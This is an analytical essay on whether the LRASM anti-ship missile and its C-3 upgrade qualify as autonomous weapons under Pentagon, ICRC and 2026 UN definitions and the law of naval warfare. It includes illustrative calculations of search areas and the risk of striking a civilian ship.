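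In September 2025, Military & Aerospace Electronics went much further than this, reporting that C-3 introduces machine learning and "advanced artificial intelligence" to plan missions, tell targets apart and coordinate attacks. According to its headline, the Navy asked Lockheed Martin for AI to double the missile's range. The article cites no source for these functions, and part of it discusses what AI could do for missiles in general. Software alone seems unlikely to double any missile's range.

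A $48.1 million order prompted the article. The Navy's notice of that order, NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) AGM-158C-3 Phase 3 Development and Integration* (2025), describes the work only as "development and integration" and doesn't mention AI. NAVAIR (2024) used the same phrase in an earlier notice about a $210 million award for the first two phases of C-3. Such notices mainly serve to justify a contract without competition, so the omission of AI proves little. Its omission from DOT&E's 2023 and 2024 reports counts for more, because DOT&E does describe the missile's new features.

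| C-3 feature | Best evidence | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer range | DOT&E and Navy budget papers | Documented, but the distance is uncertain |
| Link beyond the line of sight | DOT&E and Navy budget papers | Documented |
| Better threat target library | DOT&E | Documented, but the contents are secret |
| New C++ software | Navy budget papers, as quoted by The War Zone | Documented, but its effect on targeting is unknown |
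| Updated sensor package | Lockheed Martin | The maker's claim |
| Machine learning to tell targets apart | Military & Aerospace Electronics | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| AI for planning missions and coordinating attacks | Military & Aerospace Electronics | Unconfirmed, and vague about what the missile would decide |

Adding machine learning would not change whether the missile counts as an autonomous weapon. But commanders might be more tempted to order it to attack any ship of a given type, because they would have less reason to fear that it would mistake a tanker for a cruiser.

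The documented changes could matter more, and they have opposing effects. According to the budget papers, C-3 is to match the range of JASSM-ER, which The War Zone gives as up to 600 miles, or about 520 nautical miles. The search area for a shot at that distance is about 2,700 square nautical miles, on the earlier assumptions of a 530-knot missile, a 30-knot ship and a fresh cue. Military & Aerospace Electronics puts the range at nearly 1,000 miles, which would make the area about 7,600 square nautical miles. The magazine may have mistaken kilometers for miles, since 1,000 km is about 620 miles.

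The longer range also leaves the missile more fuel for searching. A C-3 with a range of 520 nautical miles, fired at a ship 200 nautical miles away, could search for about 36 minutes, ignoring reserves and the extra fuel it burns at low altitude. But if the new link is working and an operator sends the ship's position ten minutes before impact, the area where the ship could be shrinks to about 80 square nautical miles. So people could have more control over C-3 than over today's missile when the link works, and considerably less when an enemy jams the link during a long-range shot.

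C-3 is also late. The Navy planned to have it ready in fiscal year 2024, with the added ability to attack land targets. It then dropped land attack, and DOT&E reported that the date had moved to July–September 2026 because the programme's scope had expanded. The Aviationist still gave that date in June 2026. The Navy is not known to have announced that it met the date, and work under the August 2025 order was due to run until November 2026. C-3's functions are therefore best treated as plans.

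### Missiles that share out targets

The War Zone also reports that the data link can let LRASMs coordinate their strikes with one another, a possibility that Gubrud raised too. Neither DOT&E's descriptions nor the Navy's contract notices confirm it. In 2021, three years after LRASM entered service, Work still described weapons that share target information and coordinate their strikes after launch as yet to come.

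Missiles that divide targets among themselves appeal to a navy because they can hit more ships. Assuming that every missile hits the ship it picks, four missiles that each pick one of four ships at random will hit 2.7 different ships on average, while four that coordinate their choices will hit all four.

"Cooperation" could also mean something more modest, with each missile keeping its assigned ship. Two missiles flying well apart could locate a ship at once by comparing the directions from which they receive its radar signal, without either having to fly on for a second reading. They could also time their arrival to overwhelm the ship's defences.

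Even dividing up the targets wouldn't necessarily make the missiles autonomous. If an operator has selected a group of five ships, the directive seems to allow the missiles to determine which of them hits which ship. It probably also allows two missiles to swap ships that people assigned to them individually, since an operator still selected both ships. If the order is to attack any warship in an area, the missiles are autonomous whether or not they communicate. Communication does add a risk, because a missile that misidentifies a tanker as a cruiser could pass the error on to the rest.

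The Navy's tests with several missiles don't show that the missiles can divide targets among themselves. In March 2025, according to Army Recognition, the Navy fired seven LRASMs from F/A-18s at a single moving target, so the test didn't require them to divide targets.

### Why an outsider could miss the change

Arms control has often relied on things that other countries can see or count, such as missile silos and submarine launch tubes. An LRASM programmed to attack any ship of a given class would look the same, on the aircraft and in flight, as one assigned a particular ship. The difference might be a few lines of mission data that the crew loads before take-off.

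A test might not reveal the change either. Suppose three target ships are at sea and the missile hits the one with a certain radar. An observer can't tell whether the testers assigned it that ship or programmed it to attack anything with that radar. The observer would need to see the order, or a test where the two orders lead to different results, such as one where the assigned ship has left and a similar ship has taken its place.

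The mission-planning software and the crews' manuals could answer the question, but they are not public. DOT&E's classified evaluation of LRASM 1.1 will come only after testing in fiscal year 2026, according to Army Recognition. Public notices can confirm that the Navy paid for "development and integration" or that BAE improved its software, but either description could cover a change in who selects the target.

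Gubrud notes that opponents of a treaty usually object that nobody could verify it. He partly agrees, because a weapon that needs only a person's approval to attack is easy to modify to attack without it. The encrypted records he proposes would get around this because they would be used to check each attack rather than what the weapon could do.

For LRASM, such a record would have to work differently, because the missile may have no link when it matches its sensor data to a target. The launching aircraft could keep an encrypted copy of the order, including the assigned target and the time and source of the cue. After a disputed attack, investigators could examine this copy to establish whether the crew had assigned one ship, a group or a class. They would still have to trust the Navy that the missile carried only the recorded order, since the missile's own copy would have been destroyed with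 it.

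## How do international definitions and the law of naval warfare treat it?

The Pentagon's definitions apply only to American weapons. Two other definitions are influential internationally. One comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, and the other from a group of government experts meeting under the UN treaty on conventional weapons. The law of naval warfare is older than both, and its rules on missiles fired over the horizon apply whether or not the missile is autonomous.

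### The Red Cross definition

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes a recent ICRC paper that describes autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". LRASM engages its target without human intervention once the data link is gone, so its status under this definition depends on what "select" means.

In 2021 the ICRC described an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person launches it, strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a generalised "target profile". The user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or exactly when or where the strike will happen.

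LRASM matches the technical part of the ICRC's definition, because sensor readings that fit stored criteria trigger its attack. It doesn't match the part about the user, because the sailor in Lockheed Martin's video knows which ship the missile is meant to hit, though not exactly where it will strike. An LRASM with an assigned ship therefore seems to fall outside the definition, while one ordered to attack any cruiser of a given class falls inside it. The case for excluding an LRASM with an assigned ship is weaker if the cue is old, since the stored description may then fit several ships and become a generalised profile in practice.

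Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, doubts that selection is a single act. In NATO doctrine, it is a process in which people apply one criterion after another to a pool of candidates until a few remain. With LRASM, people narrow an enemy navy down to one cruiser, and software later narrows five detected objects down to ID:24. Sari would focus less on the verbs in a definition and more on how the operator and machine divide the work. This approach suits LRASM better than a yes-or-no answer, but it is harder to write into a treaty.

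### The UN text of September 2026

The UN experts have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which delegates were discussing in Geneva when the New York Times wrote about LRASM in 2014. They adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, quoted in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with technological components, all "operating together". The system must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with "loss of life" as the outcome, without intervention by anyone operating it.

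| Words in the text | Effect on an LRASM with one assigned ship |
|---|---|
| "operating together" | The satellite, the launching aircraft and the missile could all count as one system |
| "identifying" | Brings it in, because software works out which object is the cruiser |
| "selecting" | Leaves it out if a person made the selection at launch; brings it in if picking the ship out on arrival is the selection |
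| "engaging", with "loss of life" | Brings it in, because a hit would probably kill sailors |
| "without intervention by a human being" | Brings it in once the link is lost, unless the crew's choice at launch counts as an intervention |

How broadly "operating together" is read affects the last row. If the system is the missile alone, nobody operates it after launch. If the system includes the aircraft that fired it, one of the people operating the system chose the target. Sari also thinks the phrase, which is looser than the earlier drafts' requirement that the parts be "functionally integrated", might cover sensors that merely could feed information to an autonomous weapon.

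Subparagraph 25(a) does much to settle the matter. Under its first sentence, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have only set the characteristics of possible targets. Its second sentence excludes a weapon when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained before the adoption that a particular formation the personnel have identified is a specific group, but a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack is not.

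The Pentagon draws almost exactly the same line, so an LRASM sent after one tracked cruiser or one flotilla falls outside the definition, and one sent after a type of ship falls within it. Several delegations wanted a stricter rule. In the debate on 31 August, Bangladesh asked for "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target in the group (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). In den Bosch refused because the word "group" would then add nothing.

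Ireland objected to the exclusion itself. Its delegate said that the operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a weapon operates and the further it ranges. This applies to an LRASM flying on an old cue. Brazil had proposed wording to deal with the problem, and In den Bosch, who was thinking of weapons that lie dormant for a long time, suggested that people should also have to determine "the moment of engagement". That condition would hardly affect a crew firing LRASM straight at a ship 200 nautical miles away, because the crew fixes the moment of impact to within a few minutes. It would matter more for a longer-range version that could search for half an hour, because the crew would no longer control when the attack came.

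Another difference between the UN text and the Pentagon's rules could matter more for LRASM than the points above. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. The UN experts considered and rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose, and In den Bosch recorded that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". If LRASM's software would accept an order to attack any ship of a certain class, the missile has that capability, even if the Navy never uses it. Yet 25(a) depends on what people do in a particular attack. The capability test and 25(a) are easiest to reconcile if the UN text covers the missile itself but not individual attacks with an assigned ship. For a related reason, New Zealand wanted the exclusion read narrowly and said it should not exempt such systems or uses from other safeguards.

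### What would follow from being covered

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) notes that the report from the talks affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts systems that can't comply with international law. But the report isn't a treaty, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations.

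The drafts show what a binding version might demand. The most important rule for LRASM is a ban on using an autonomous weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. The ICRC (2026) singled out this rule in the July draft as one to keep. An older draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed practical measures as well. LRASM would meet some of them easily:

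- States would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make alone. An LRASM attacks once, within about an hour of launch.
- The weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without a person. LRASM reroutes itself around air defences, but Türkiye said it understood the corresponding rule in the final report to allow navigation and self-protection within limits that people have authorised.
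- People would have to be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it would have to destroy or neutralise itself. With the link jammed, only the second option is left, and the Navy hasn't disclosed what LRASM does when it finds no match.

Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final report no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Reliability would probably have been the hardest of these for LRASM to meet, because the Pentagon's testers still lacked the data to judge version 1.1 a year after the Navy fielded it.

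The ICRC (2026) wants any treaty to go further by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military "by nature". A cruiser fits that description but a freighter carrying ammunition does not, so the rule would prohibit using autonomous weapons against the freighter, even though its cargo can make it a lawful target.

In November the convention's members had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty based on the report. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, 70 of them voting members. That was a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but the convention decides by consensus. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and Austria warned that another mandate only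 to deliberate would settle nothing.

Austria did not get the mandate it wanted. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree to negotiate a legally binding ban. The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that under the compromise reached on 20 November, experts will keep drafting rules until 2028 and will themselves recommend whether those rules should be binding.

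### A commander and troops

Much of the argument in Geneva has been about control rather than definitions. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It was meant to exclude cases where a person is nominally in charge but has no real influence on the attack, such as when an operator presses a button whenever a light comes on. Christof Heyns, the UN expert on extrajudicial executions quoted in the New York Times's 2014 article, compared meaningful human control to the control a commander has over troops.

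Commanders give an order, set its limits and leave the rest, including aiming each rifle, to people they have trained. If that is meaningful control, a person needn't approve each step of LRASM's attack either. Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), written for the US Army War College, similarly argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them their missions and decide when and where to use them.

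Deveraux's argument is too broad if it treats designing and launching a weapon as always enough for control, because then no weapon could ever be out of control. Unlike Deveraux, Cameroon said on 31 August that human design and programming don't establish meaningful control at the moment a weapon uses force. Deveraux, however, also wants certified planners, restrictions on each mission and investigations when something goes wrong.

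Commanders can usually cancel an order to attack, and if the radio is dead, their troops can still judge for themselves. A patrol ordered to attack a headquarters may find that the building is now a hospital and hold its fire. Once the link to an LRASM is lost, its crew can't cancel the attack, and the missile, as far as is publicly known, checks only whether it has found the right ship.

Control at launch is enough only if the crew's decision can replace both recall and the judgement that troops would use on the spot. That seems possible when the flight is short, the target report is recent and few other ships are nearby, because little can happen that the crew hasn't already considered. Artillery crews have worked this way for centuries. Relying on control at launch is much harder to accept when the missile flies for an hour into crowded water on an old report. A commander who sends troops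 out of contact also relies on knowing how they behave under pressure, and for LRASM that knowledge would have to come from realistic tests.

Governments haven't agreed on whether humans must keep control of a weapon after launch. Türkiye stated that the UN report should not be read as requiring constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use, and Russia wants to leave the methods of control to each state. Both positions allow a state to exercise control only at launch.

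### The naval manuals

No treaty has a rule specifically about over-the-horizon missiles, so navies consult manuals. These are not themselves binding, but they state what their authors understand the law to be.

The best known is the San Remo Manual of 1994, by an international group of lawyers and naval officers. It provides that missiles, including those with over-the-horizon capabilities, "shall be used in conformity with the principles of target discrimination". Those principles include the following:

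- Attackers may aim only at military objectives. Merchant ships are civilian unless their cargo or conduct makes them military objectives.
- Attackers must take all feasible measures to find out whether other ships are in the area of attack, and do everything feasible to hit only military objectives.
- They must not fire if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If this becomes apparent later, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

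The US Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* sets a more technical test. Over-the-horizon missiles are lawful if their own sensors, or the outside targeting data crews use with them, are "sufficient to ensure effective target discrimination". LRASM can therefore meet the test even when jamming cuts off outside data, provided its own sensors are good enough. The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, published in 2023 by scholars connected with the US Naval War College, takes the same general approach and subjects these missiles to the ordinary rules on targeting.

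The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest one to apply to LRASM, because a crew can't suspend an attack by a missile it can't communicate with. Crews can't call back a shell in flight either, and nobody thinks shells are unlawful for that reason, but a shell lands within a minute or two. The longer a missile flies beyond recall, the more its crew has to find out before firing.

### One attack in open ocean, one near a shipping lane

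Suppose a patrol aircraft identifies an enemy cruiser in mid-ocean, and a bomber fires one LRASM at it from 200 nautical miles. Civilian traffic is thin, say one ship per 10,000 square nautical miles. In a second attack, the same cruiser is near a busy shipping lane, with one civilian ship per 20 square nautical miles. As in the earlier examples, assume the software mistakes any given ship for the cruiser 1% of the time. These rates are invented, and the areas are the worst cases calculated earlier.

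| Attack | Search area (square nautical miles) | Civilian ships in it, on average | Chance that at least one passes as the cruiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean, fresh cue | 400 | 0.04 | 0.04% |
| Open ocean, cue 30 minutes old | 2,200 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Shipping lane, update ten minutes before impact | 80 | 4 | 4% |
| Shipping lane, fresh cue | 400 | 20 | 18% |
| Shipping lane, cue 30 minutes old | 2,200 | 110 | 67% |

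The open-ocean attack looks lawful. A cruiser is a military objective, someone has identified it, and the crew can establish that hardly anyone else is nearby. Losing the data link makes little legal difference because, even with an old targeting cue, there are almost no civilian ships for the missile to find.

Near the shipping lane, the attack in the last row would be very hard to justify. The crew would be firing into a circle with about a hundred civilian ships, knowing that the software might well accept one of them as its target. Before firing, the crew would have to consider the feasible alternatives: getting a newer report, waiting for the cruiser to leave the lane, or keeping an aircraft close enough to send an update late in the flight. If none of these worked, the crew might have to hold fire.

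Better software could change that answer. If it mistook a civilian ship for the cruiser only once in 10,000 times, the 67% would fall to about 1%. But none of the manuals gives an acceptable error rate, so a commander has to judge what is reasonable, and only people with access to the Navy's secret test data can judge it well.

The Pentagon's label doesn't determine whether the attacks in these examples are lawful. The legally worst shot is semi-autonomous, because a person chose one ship. If the crew in mid-ocean instead ordered the missile to attack any enemy warship in an area the crew knew was empty of other traffic, the missile would be autonomous, but the attack could still be lawful.

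Hitting the wrong ship is also not always a failure under the law. A missile that misses its assigned cruiser and sinks an enemy destroyer has still hit a lawful target. Even the *Atlantic Conveyor* was probably a lawful target, because it was carrying military helicopters.

### Is the label legally unimportant?

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics define autonomous weapons so broadly that the term covers anti-radar missiles and the automatic guns that have protected ships for decades. They then fault the whole category for failing to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, mainly governs how people use weapons. In wars between states, Wood writes, applying it to military equipment is often a fairly simple matter of recognising objects. An anti-tank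 weapon isn't unlawful in itself just because it might hit a bulldozer by mistake. Even using it near bulldozers may be lawful, depending on the expected harm to civilians, the military advantage and whether a more discriminating weapon is available.

This argument is persuasive for LRASM, whose targets are large, distinctive and often far from civilians. The law forbids outright any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, but LRASM plainly isn't one.

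Surrender is a harder case. Wood argues that the law protects only those who clearly express an intention to surrender, and that machines can reliably recognise gestures such as laying down arms and raising hands. But he also notes that a ship can surrender by lowering its flag, which an infrared seeker is unlikely to notice. He makes a different argument about soldiers too badly wounded to fight. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so it expects less of someone firing from far away. Extending that argument to a surrendering ship would be troubling, because LRASM is built for crews who know less than they would like, and the less they could reasonably have known, the less a court could blame them. The duty to do everything feasible first, which can include not firing, keeps the standard from becoming meaningless.

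Sari's work suggests that the label still matters legally. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. An operator who has preselected a target must verify it before launch. Sari argues that when the weapon picks targets from a category, nobody can fully meet this duty at launch, because it applies to the actual object attacked and nobody yet knows which object that will be. The protocol's detailed rules mostly concern attacks that affect people on land, but the San Remo Manual has a similar duty for the sea. So the label depends on whether the operator orders an attack on a particular cruiser or on any cruiser, and that choice also affects when someone has to verify the target. If an LRASM can't report back, no person can do so after launch.

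One can also accept everything Wood says about single attacks and still object that the law of naval warfare doesn't limit how many such missiles a country may buy, sell or aim at a rival's fleet in peacetime. If every navy acquired LRASMs and fired each one lawfully, the arms race that Gubrud fears would still have happened. Bangladesh's delegate told the UN experts that states restrain weapons when doing so serves their security better than keeping them, which is a different reason from protecting civilians in a given attack.

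Governments have acted before for reasons beyond the single attack. In 1995 they added a protocol to this convention banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies were using them widely. Such a treaty has to define the weapon it restricts, so if the experts recommend a binding text by 2028, the meaning of "selecting" will have legal consequences for missiles like LRASM that it doesn't have today.
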